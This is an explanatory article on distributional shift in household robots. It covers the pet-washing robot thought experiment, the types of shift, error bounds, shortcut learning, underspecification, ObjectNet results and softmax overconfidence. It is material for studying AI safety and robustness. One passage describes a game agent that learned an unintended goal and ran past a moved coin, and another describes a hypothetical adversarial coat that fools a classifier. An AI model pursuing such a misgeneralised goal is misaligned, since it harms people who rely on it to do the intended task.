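# Distributional shift: why household robots fail in conditions they were not trained for

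## What distributional shift is, and the robot that washes a pet

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. A system that did well on its training data can fail on the new data, sometimes while assigning high confidence to its answers. The problem occurs in medical software, speech recognition and self-driving cars. It also occurs in household robots, where a wrong answer can cause a wrong physical movement.

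A cleaning robot has been a stock example of distributional shift since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In the example for distributional shift, the office contains pets, which the robot never met in training, and it tries to wash them with soap. The paper doesn't explain why, but the natural reading is that everything the robot handled in training was either something to clean or something to clean around, and it put the pets in the first group.

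The same passage gives a second case, in which harsh cleaning materials that worked on factory floors do damage in an office. Elsewhere in the paper, the robot moves from an office to a dangerous factory floor. *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), Google's announcement of the paper, again has the robot move from a factory to an office.

Later accounts moved the robot into the home, but most left out the pet. Simon Fraser University's course notes, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, contrast a factory floor with a home's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a household robot whose way of mopping is safe at home but might not be in a factory. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot called Tony that must carry a hot drink past a person or a dog without spilling it on either.

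All of these are thought experiments. Crowe (2016), in *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, quoted Olah calling the paper's problems "minor issues today". Tsai and colleagues label their household scenarios hypothetical, though they tie them to documented incidents and robot experiments where they can. The pet example imagines a household robot failing in a way that some of the 2016 authors had seen for themselves in a speech recogniser. Such a system, when trained on clean speech, does very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

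### Training and the assumption behind it

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. In a cleaning robot the input, written $x$, might be a patch of a camera image, and the list might run: bare floor, rug, towel, plate, spill. Call the correct label $y$. Developers collect many pairs of image and label. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower its average loss, where the loss is a score that rises when the model's answer is wrong. For a model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and $n$ training pairs, training pushes down

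$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Most classifiers also output a probability that their answer is correct. This probability is called the model's confidence, and it can be wrong too.

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and it is usually another trained network. In a modular robot, the classifier passes the label "towel" to a later stage, which picks an action that suits towels. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead maps camera images and an instruction such as "clean the room" directly to robot movements. It may have no internal label for the pet, but the notation still works if $y$ stands for the right action.

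Developers want low loss on inputs the robot has yet to receive, and they use low loss on the training pairs as a stand-in. To connect the two, they usually assume that training data and later data are independent draws from the same probability distribution, or "IID" (independent and identically distributed). LessWrong's explanatory page *Distributional Shifts* notes that this assumption sometimes allows a proof that a method will generalise. But people who say that a model generalises well usually mean that it works on new data with a somewhat different distribution, which the proof doesn't cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the IID assumption the "closed-world assumption" and reports that system developers often rely on it.

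Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution the system meets once deployed. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define shift as an inequality between the two joint distributions of inputs and labels, which in this notation is

$$p_0(x,y)\neq p^*(x,y).$$

Taken literally, the inequality holds for almost any robot a company could sell, because no customer's home exactly matches the training homes. Knowing only that a shift has occurred is therefore of little use to an engineer, who also needs to know how large it is and which part of the distribution changed.

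An out-of-distribution input is a single input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Distributional shift is a difference between two whole distributions, and it can happen even when no single input is unusual. A robot that saw a few dogs in training and now works in a kennel faces a large shift, though each dog looks familiar.

### Four ways the data can change

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the joint distribution:

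$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The first split separates how often each kind of image occurs from what the right label is for that image. The second separates how often each kind of object occurs from what that object looks like. In each standard kind of shift, one factor in a split changes and the other stays the same.

**Covariate shift** changes the inputs and leaves the correct answers alone:

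$$p_0(x)\neq p^*(x),\qquad p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x).$$

In the household case, the shift comes from dim light. Developers photographed rugs and towels by day, but the robot works in the evening. The objects are the same, but the images are darker and flatter than nearly all of those in training. Hodge and colleagues give the same example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then runs at night. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. A change of material can also cause a shift. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) describes a hypothetical robot that learned about ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one.

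**Label shift** changes how common each kind of thing is, while the things themselves look as they did before:

$$p_0(y)\neq p^*(y),\qquad p_0(x\mid y)=p^*(x\mid y).$$

Suppose the training homes had a few animals and the new home has many. It may not be obvious why this should hurt, since a dog in the new home looks like a dog in the old ones. The trouble comes from ambiguous views. As an illustration with invented numbers, let 1 in 100 dark shapes on the floor be an animal in the training homes, and the rest rugs. Let a certain blurred view from the doorway arise from 60% of animals and 10% of rugs. By Bayes' rule the chance that such a view shows an animal is

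$$\frac{0.01\times 0.6}{0.01\times 0.6+0.99\times 0.1}\approx 0.06.$$

In a home where 20 in 100 of the dark shapes are animals, the same calculation gives a probability of $0.12/(0.12+0.08)=0.6$ that the shape is an animal. A classifier that learned the odds from its training data will keep guessing "rug" for that view, which was a good guess in training but is wrong 60% of the time in this home.

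The example also shows that label shift and covariate shift are different claims, because the right probability for a given image has changed. The difference is subtle, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, both assumptions can hold at once, for example when the label is deterministic. If there were never any doubt about what an image showed, more animals would mean more images of animals, but the correct answer for each image would stay the same.

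**Concept shift** leaves the images as they were and changes what counts as the right answer:

$$p_0(x)=p^*(x),\qquad p_0(y\mid x)\neq p^*(y\mid x).$$

A crumpled cloth on the floor is rubbish in one home and the pet's bed in another, though images of the two may be identical. Many household labels depend on a frame of reference, including "rubbish", "dirty", "finished with" and "in the way". The textbook chapter notes that it sounds odd for the correct label to change ("a cat is a cat, no?"). That objection is fair for cats but has less force for these household labels. More photographs of cloths from the first home will not help. The robot needs other information, such as what the second family does with its cloths.

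**A class absent from training** is the case of the washed pet. For some label $k$,

$$p_0(y=k)=0,\qquad p^*(y=k)>0.$$

Writers disagree about how to classify the arrival of a new class. Hodge and colleagues treat it as a form of label shift, which is defensible because the class's frequency rises from zero. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) uses the term "open-set label shift" when one class appears only in the test data, the known classes may become more or less common, and each known class keeps its old appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses two independent axes. One is semantic shift, where new categories appear, and the other is covariate shift, where the category stays the same and other features vary.

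A class that is absent from the training data deserves separate treatment because one remedy for covariate shift cannot help with it. When developers can estimate how the inputs have changed, they can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of this estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. Weighting can make ten training pictures of dogs count as a thousand, though somewhat unreliably, but in the extreme case of the pet there are no pictures to weight. And if the classifier's list of labels has no entry for animals, every answer it can give is wrong, however high its confidence score.

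Hodge and colleagues say a class may be missing from the training data because examples were too expensive or dangerous to collect, or occurred too rarely. They also distinguish between cases inside and outside a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its engineers specify that it should work, although both may be unfamiliar to the robot. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for European roads, while a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training images hardly include one. Whether a cat is inside a household robot's domain depends on the maker's specification. If it reads "homes without animals", the cat is outside the domain and someone has used the robot where it was not meant to go. If it reads "homes", the cat is inside the domain and the training data were incomplete.

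In real homes, these cases can occur together. If a family gets a puppy in December, the robot faces darker rooms, a new animal and a blanket it should no longer treat as laundry. Developers also cannot easily check which assumption holds, because they have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ but little or none from $p^*$, and the covariate-shift assumption is a claim about labels under $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. They consider its untestability more worrying for safety, because a method that relies on a false assumption may fail silently.

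The four kinds also come from classification, and they poorly describe one change that a robot faces. For policies that learn by trial and reward, Hodge and colleagues report a division between shifts in what the system senses and shifts in how the world responds to its actions. Night-time belongs to the first group and a change in friction to the second. A robot on a freshly waxed floor will slide further than it did in training, even though its camera may show nothing unusual.

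### Two requirements

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that "performs reasonably" on $p^*$, which they defined in two parts. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that ideally it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. Detecting this requires some signal inside the system that reliably changes when its errors become more likely.

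A system can meet either requirement without the other. A robot that stops at every unfamiliar sock warns of its limits but leaves the floor dirty. Nobody would want a robot that performs well in nearly every home but scrubs the cat in the one home that has one.

With the pet, the robot has to rely mostly on the second requirement. No label on the classifier's list is correct, so the classifier can't perform well on that input until someone changes the list or the training data. The robot may still be able to notice that something is wrong. Amodei and colleagues make this point about methods that estimate a model's error rate without labels. Even if the new data look so different from the old that accurate predictions are hopeless, the method only has to output a large estimate of the risk. Similarly, leaving an animal alone is much easier than naming it, since the robot can put the sponge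 down without identifying the animal as a cat.

Ten years later, Tsai and colleagues ask for something stricter. They accept that a household robot may fail at its task when the task or the home is new to it, but hold that novelty "should not silently suspend any applicable safety requirement". The 2026 version would rule out a robot that rarely harms an animal, which the word "often" in the 2016 version would allow. It would do so at least where someone has specified the requirement and the robot still has the information, time and control to act safely. These conditions are demanding, and the robot may lack the information it needs if no sensor or model detects the animal.

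### Other reasons a robot might wash a pet

An owner who comes home to a soapy cat cannot tell from that alone what went wrong. At least three causes other than distributional shift could produce the same result, and they need different repairs.

A robot might also wash a cat because its objective is wrong. Suppose it identifies the cat correctly, but its designers rewarded it for removing dirt and specified nothing about animals. If the cat is muddy, the robot washes it. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from distributional shift because a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More photographs of cats would help this robot recognize them but would not stop it from washing them. In the shift case, the objective is sound but the robot misreads what is in front of it, so more photographs might well help. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist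 Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an objective can be incomplete. The request "clean the kitchen" carries the unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia.

These two are harder to separate than the test suggests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an agent that learned to play a platform game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. The reward had been correct throughout, but training had left two goals indistinguishable, and the agent had learned the unintended one. This became visible only after the shift. A cleaning robot could likewise learn "wash whatever is soft and on the floor" from homes where that rule never gave a bad result. This still counts as failure under shift, but the robot behaves much like one with a bad objective,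 and it may pursue that objective skilfully.

A deliberate attack is another possible cause. Someone might work out that a certain pattern makes the classifier answer "towel", then dress the cat in a coat with that pattern. Images of that coat are also out-of-distribution inputs, so being out of distribution does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary cat wandering in. But an attacker chooses inputs because they make this particular model fail, and can choose new ones after a repair. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, accordingly lists robustness to distributional shift and robustness to adversaries as separate problems. Tsai and colleagues write from a security perspective, but say that their notion of open-world safety does not require protection against adversarial physical conditions.

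The last case is an ordinary software fault. Suppose the classifier has learned about cats and outputs label 7, "cat", but a programmer's mistake in a lookup table changes it to label 8, "towel". This robot would wash cats even in the developer's laboratory, on the images it trained on, so a routine test should catch the fault. Under distributional shift, by contrast, every component does what its developers built it to do, and the robot passes tests on familiar data.

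Faults can also cause shifts. Hodge and colleagues list several among the sources of covariate shift: a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that has worn and begun to vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A robot with a loose camera may fail on a cat it has seen every day for a year, because the blurred images are new to it. Retraining on blurred images might restore its performance, but tightening the camera would be easier.

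## Why good results on training data do not carry over

The average loss of a model over a distribution is called its risk. For a distribution $p$ it is

$$R_p(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A household robot's classifier has one risk on the training distribution, $R_{p_0}(f)$, and another in the customer's home, $R_{p^*}(f)$. The sum that training reduces is an estimate of $R_{p_0}(f)$, because every pair in it came from $p_0$.

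A model could do well on that sum by memorising the training images, so developers also set some images aside at random before training and measure the error on them afterwards. This held-out test catches memorisation. But the held-out images, like the training images, come from $p_0$ and not from the customer's home, so a good score supports conclusions only about future data from $p_0$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the held-out test as a contract about average performance on such data.

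As an illustration with invented numbers, take a classifier that errs on 2% of objects and 60% of animals. If animals make up 1% of the data, its error rate is

$$0.99\times 0.02+0.01\times 0.60\approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6%. In a home where animals are 20% of what the robot sees, the error rate of the same classifier is

$$0.80\times 0.02+0.20\times 0.60=0.136,$$

or 13.6%. The classifier is no worse at recognising anything than it was before. It simply meets more of what it was always bad at.

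The same example shows why training left the weakness in place. Halving the error on animals would lower the training risk by 0.3 percentage points. Developers could get the same improvement by reducing the error on objects from 2% to 1.7%, which may well be easier. In the new home, however, halving the error on animals would lower the risk by 6 points, while the improvement on objects would lower it by only about a quarter of a point. If the training data contain no animals, the classifier's error on animals has no effect on its training risk, which stays at 2% even if it gets every animal wrong.

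### A bound on the error in a new home

The two risks are not unrelated, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how far apart they can be. Their theorem covers classifiers with two labels, which for a cleaning robot could be "wash" and "leave alone". In the notation used here, and leaving out a term for the error of estimating the distance from a finite sample, it reads

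$$R_{p^*}(f)\le R_{p_0}(f)+\tfrac12 d(p_0,p^*)+\lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution, which developers can measure.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the total error of the best joint model across the training homes and the new home. The best joint model is the classifier with the lowest such total, out of all those that training could in principle produce. $\lambda$ is large when the right answers conflict between homes, as they do for the crumpled cloth that is rubbish in one home and the pet's bed in another.

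The middle term is a distance between the distributions, and its definition is less obvious:

$$\tfrac12 d(p_0,p^*)=\sup_{h,h'}\Big|\Pr_{p_0}[h\neq h']-\Pr_{p^*}[h\neq h']\Big|.$$

Two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ that training could produce can disagree at different rates in the training homes and the new home. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all such pairs.

The proof shows why disagreement is the right thing to measure. If the robot's model and the best joint model both make few errors in the training homes, they mostly agree there. The distance limits how much more often they can disagree in the new home. The best joint model also makes few errors in the new home, so a model that mostly agrees with it there cannot make many.

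The bound is quite informative at first when applied to the pet. Suppose the training homes have no animals, and animals make up 20% of the images in the new home. Two classifiers could give the same answers for every object, while one answers "wash" for every animal and the other "leave alone". They would never disagree in the training homes but would disagree on 20% of images in the new home, so half the distance is at least 0.20. For a model with 2% training error, the upper bound on error in the new home is then at least 22%, even if $\lambda$ is zero. The actual error could be close to that, since a model that is wrong on 2% of objects and on every animal has an error rate of 21.6% there.

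The distance depends on the worst pair of classifiers, and modern networks are flexible enough to represent pairs that make it very large. Suppose one classifier labels everything "leave alone". The other does the same, except that it recognises the new home by its wallpaper and labels everything there "wash". The two agree on every training image but disagree on every image from the new home. Half the distance is then 1, so the bound allows the robot to be wrong 100% of the time.

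Ben-David and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with much simpler models. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. To estimate the distance between source and target, they trained another classifier to tell the two kinds of product review apart, since data that are easy to separate are far apart. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. This was an underestimate, and a valid ceiling needs an overestimate, which is computationally intractable for these classifiers. They also could not estimate $\lambda$ without labelled data from the target, and they point out that anyone with enough of that would not need to adapt a model trained elsewhere. They left $\lambda$ out because they considered it negligible for reviews, where praise for a book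 and praise for a kettle use many of the same words.

The experiments supported the bound as a rough guide. Sources estimated to be further from the target gave higher error on it. A robot maker could use the same method to find which of several homes looks least like the training data, using only unlabelled images. The maker would not learn how often the robot will fail there, and because the bound gives only the maximum error, the robot might not fail at all.

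### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose developers train a network on photos of towels, mostly lying on bathroom tiles, and cushions, mostly lying on carpet. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, and responding to either the towel's shape or the tiles will lower it. The loss depends only on the network's answer, not on which feature produced it.

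The tiles may also be easier to learn than the towel's shape, because they fill much of the picture and look alike from most angles, while a towel can be folded, crumpled or hanging off a chair. Once the network gets the towel photographs right by relying on the tiles, the loss on those photographs is close to zero, so further training does little to make it learn the shape. A few towels on carpet will still produce errors, but a large network can memorise these exceptions.

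The held-out test does not reveal the shortcut, which causes an error when a cat lies down on the bathroom floor. The test images are a random selection from the same collection, with the same share of towels on tiles, so the shortcut works as well on them as it did in training. Making the held-out set ten times larger would only measure the same misleading score more precisely.

Texture can serve as a shortcut in the same way. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) cites a 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that convolutional networks, then the usual kind for images, rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. A cleaning robot that relies on texture could mistake a long-haired cat for a bath mat, because the two have similar textures despite their very different shapes.

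Some shortcuts are informative, so a model that ignores them does worse on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using knowledge that the photograph did not contain. The model therefore had to use the ink to reach the lowest possible training risk. When a clinic uses the model to help make a diagnosis, doctors have not yet drawn the ink.

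Newer models still use the background to identify objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They filled in the holes and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Six representative models shown only the backgrounds picked the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Across 35 models, accuracy on the pasted images fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points as the background went from closely related to the object to unrelated.

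Pasting objects onto backgrounds makes odd pictures, but the decline in accuracy remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. The classifiers still relied mostly on the objects, since accuracy on plain or noisy backgrounds was only 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. On some backgrounds, however, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene, and these were more often human environments than natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more uniform and so create stronger expectations. If so, household backgrounds may mislead classifiers less than natural ones do.

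### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Results from pasted images may not hold for real ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested real images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. This gave the test unusually good control, because no photographer chooses the shot and the background at each camera hardly changes.

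"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, close enough together that the species were the same. Ten locations supplied both training images, taken on even-numbered days, and test images, taken on odd-numbered days. Nine others supplied only test images, and the last was used to choose between versions of the model. The classifier was a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained further on about 13,500 camera-trap images covering 15 classes, such as coyote, bobcat and bird.

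| Images used | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at the new locations, even though every species there had been in the training data. Label shift probably doesn't explain the increase, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras.

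Cropping out most of the scenery shrank the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 points to 11, so the background appears to account for a good part of it. But cropping is a partial fix at best, since the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The remaining gap may come from the ground and leaves still visible around the animal, and from differences in lighting and camera angle.

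Beery and colleagues deliberately split the data by odd and even days because they found that splitting it at a single date made the test harder, as the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. Even a fixed camera's images shift if it stays out long enough, and so would the images from a robot that stays in one house while the family redecorates.

The experiment used a 2018 model and a small number of training locations, so the exact error rates would be different today. It also deliberately included no new species, so it did not cover the pet's case. In practice, new backgrounds and new species come together. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" when a classifier moves to a new region, because of both the new backgrounds and the species missing from its training data.

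### Equal test scores, different models

At least two rules fit the training data for the towels on tiles, one based on the floor and the other on the towel's shape. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Arbitrary details determine which of these models a developer gets.

Researchers trained the same network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training. On ordinary held-out images, the 50 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the size of the effect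 depends greatly on the kind of shift.

Choosing the model with the best held-out score would hardly have helped, because the correlations between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the distorted images were weak, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. More data did not fully solve the problem either. Thirty versions of a larger model, first trained on 300 million images, were much more accurate on pixelated images (55.5%), but the spread in their accuracy was still about nine times as large as on ordinary images.

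D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared two of them closely. On photographs from the four camera types in the training data, the two had nearly identical calibration, which is how well a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right. On photographs from a fifth camera type, absent from training, their calibration differed markedly.

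Underspecification differs from the surgical ink failure in that a good model may exist among the equally scored ones, but the developer can't identify it from the score. In the ink case, every well-trained model should have the same defect, since using the ink is the way to get the lowest training risk. The two imaginary classifiers that disagreed only about animals are an extreme case of underspecification. If the data contain no animals, a maker could train the robot's software twice, get the same result on every test in its own flats, and ship the version that treats animals as laundry. The agent that ran past the moved coin is a similar case.

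The missing information therefore has to come from outside the training data. Developers can build a test that distinguishes between the candidate models, such as one that includes animals, but only if they anticipate that the robot may encounter animals.

### How data become tidier than homes

Much of the difference between training data and homes comes from how people take pictures. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) note in *ObjectNet* that the big image collections draw on sites such as Flickr, where people upload photographs they want others to see. Few of them would upload a picture of, for example, a kettle lying on its side behind a laundry basket. Beery and colleagues also observe that photographers prefer subjects that are well lit, in focus and centred.

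Paying people to take new pictures does not remove the problem. Barbu and colleagues point out that workers who get no detailed instructions choose convenient places and convenient ways of doing things. Staff at a robotics company that records its own training data may do the same. They may clear the floor before a recording, close the curtains to keep the light steady, and start again if a dog walks through. These are reasonable ways to get a clean recording, but they remove conditions from the training data that the robot will meet in customers' homes.

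Vision models can score much higher on clean images than on real ones. *PoseBench* (2026) compared how well ten families of vision models tell an object's orientation, using a ranking score where 1 is perfect. Every family did worse on real images than on template images. The best, DINOv2, fell from 0.932 to 0.736, a relative loss of 21%, and the worst, DeiT III, lost 40%.

Simulated scenes are even more selective than recorded data, because somebody has to decide to put each object in. Barbu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that simulated data were much easier than real data for the models of the day. That may no longer be true. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about degraded videos, the Qwen 3.5 models scored higher on real videos than on synthetic ones, with 65.7% against 56.0% for the smallest model and 82.2% against 80.3% for the largest. The two sets contain different videos,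 so this doesn't show that real conditions have become easy. Some models also swapped places in the ranking between the two sets, which is more worrying for a developer because the model that does best in simulation may be the wrong one to ship. Simulation can still help as a source of varied training data.

### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to measure how well vision models recognize household objects that are not in their typical positions. They asked paid workers to photograph things in their own homes, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints, and one of 50 rotations of the object. A worker might have to lay a chair on its back in the bedroom and photograph it from above. An animated box on the phone's screen showed the required position. The workers saw almost no example pictures, so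 that they would not look for typical examples of each object.

For the collection, 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 images, of which about half passed the checks. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of pictures on screens, taken by people who did not own the object. The final set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. It has no training images, and its licence forbids training models on it.

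Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 on the shared classes. Performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, from 2016, labelled 29% of the images correctly. People got about 95%, a preliminary figure based on seven annotators. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* quoted Boris Katz, one of the team, as saying that a robot should recognise an upside-down chair on the floor "and not say it is a backpack".

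Because the conditions were random, Barbu and colleagues could measure how much each one affected accuracy. For each class, they compared the conditions in which ResNet-152 did best and worst, and found a difference of about 15% for the room, 15% for the viewpoint and 20% for the rotation. When they kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level. They also made an exception to their rule against training on these images, and trained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. A few images were not enough for the model to learn the new conditions. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 45% with 16 examples per class, and reached only 50% with 64.

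Borji argued that part of the drop had another cause. ImageNet photographs usually show one object, while many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a model that names the table under a banana is marked wrong. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 images and ran the models on the boxes alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Overall, cropping recovered about 10–15% relative to the published results, but a large gap remained. He also found many images that people would struggle with. Cropping makes the test of the models fairer, but the result is less reassuring for robots, which have to find an object before they can crop to it.

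The 50 ResNet-50 models from the seed experiment all had an accuracy close to 26% on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on about 51% of the images on average. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, they disagreed on about 25%. Some of the increase follows from low accuracy alone, since two models that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers. Still, two households using different models from this set would see quite different mistakes.

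The 2019 scores are badly out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that the largest version of its model scored 88.2% on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and that a competitor, SigLIP 2, scored 88.0%. *DINOv3* (2025), which learned from images without labels, scored 13 points higher than its predecessor and slightly lower than Perception Encoder. Perception Encoder scored lower on ImageNet itself, at 85.4%, but that figure covers all 1,000 classes, so it does not show that odd angles are now easier than ordinary ones.

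The reason the scores rose is less clear. Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion pairs of web images and captions. These probably include many upside-down chairs, so ObjectNet may be much closer to this model's training distribution than it was to ResNet-152's. The improvement could come from better generalisation, broader training data, or both. *LAION-C* (2025) tried to separate these explanations by using artificial distortions that were probably absent from web training data. The best models matched or slightly outperformed human observers, who had been far ahead a few years earlier. This suggests that broader training data does not fully explain the improvement, at least for distorted pictures of familiar things.

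On harder visual tasks, models still score lower on problems labelled out-of-distribution. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and paper folding, and labels one set of problems in-distribution and another out-of-distribution. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first set and 80.6% on the second, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. But the models had no special training on either set, so the second may simply be harder.

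Model size also matters, because a robot may not be able to run the largest model. The smallest version of Perception Encoder has about a twentieth of the parameters of the largest. It scored 7 points lower on ImageNet but 16 points lower on ObjectNet, where it reached 71.9%. A manufacturer that compared the two models only on ImageNet would underestimate how much accuracy the smaller one can lose. These scores measure how well a model names objects in photographs, not how often a robot completes a physical task.

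ObjectNet cannot resolve the case of the washed pet, because Barbu and colleagues left out living things, which workers could not safely pick up and rotate. Its classes include dog beds, pet food containers and stuffed animals, but not dogs. Models achieved the recent high scores on kinds of objects they already had labels for.

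## How a classifier gives an unfamiliar animal a confident wrong label

Suppose a cleaning robot's classifier has four labels: rug, cushion, toy and shoe. The robot's camera photographs a cat asleep on the floor. The classifier has to assign one of the four labels to the picture. It may also assign that label high confidence, because confidence only measures how well the label fits the picture compared with the other three.

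### From pixels to a label

The classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. The network's layers turn these into a shorter list of numbers called features, each of which responds to a pattern such as a woolly texture or a rounded outline. Training shaped the features only to separate rugs, cushions, toys and shoes. A feature for woolly texture helps with that and will probably respond to fur too. The network may well have no feature for whiskers, because one would not have helped it separate those objects.

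The last layer computes a score for each label, which is a weighted sum of the features. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the sleeping cat produce scores of 6 for rug, 3 for cushion, 2 for toy and 1 for shoe. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

For "rug" this gives

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{3}+e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx\frac{403}{434}\approx 0.93.$$

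The classifier therefore labels the cat "rug", with 93% confidence. Its four probabilities have to add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". In the training homes, where every object was a rug, cushion, toy or shoe, 93% could be a fair estimate of the chance that the object was a rug. For the cat, it means only that "rug" scored well above the other three labels.

Subtracting 5 from every score gives 1, −2, −3 and −4. This divides every exponential by $e^5$, which cancels, so the confidence in "rug" is still 93%. The higher scores might come from a clear picture of a rug and the lower ones from an object that matches no label well, but softmax gives the same probabilities for both. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs instead use the scores' overall level, which softmax discards.

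### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Standard training does not ensure that an unfamiliar object gets four similar scores, which would give a confidence near 25%. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. This loss falls as the correct label's score rises relative to the others, so training widens the gaps between scores on familiar images. It does not limit the gaps on unfamiliar ones.

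Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that the gaps can grow without limit in a common kind of network. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

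Take an input $x$ and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many of them, the input must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for label $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

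where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The label with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns that growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. In the rug example, merely doubling the scores to 12, 6, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 93% to 99.7%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have identical $v_k$ in a region, which a normally trained network should satisfy.

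The theorem concerns inputs whose values are scaled up enormously, but pixel values have a maximum, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It also does not cover attention layers, which many newer vision models use.

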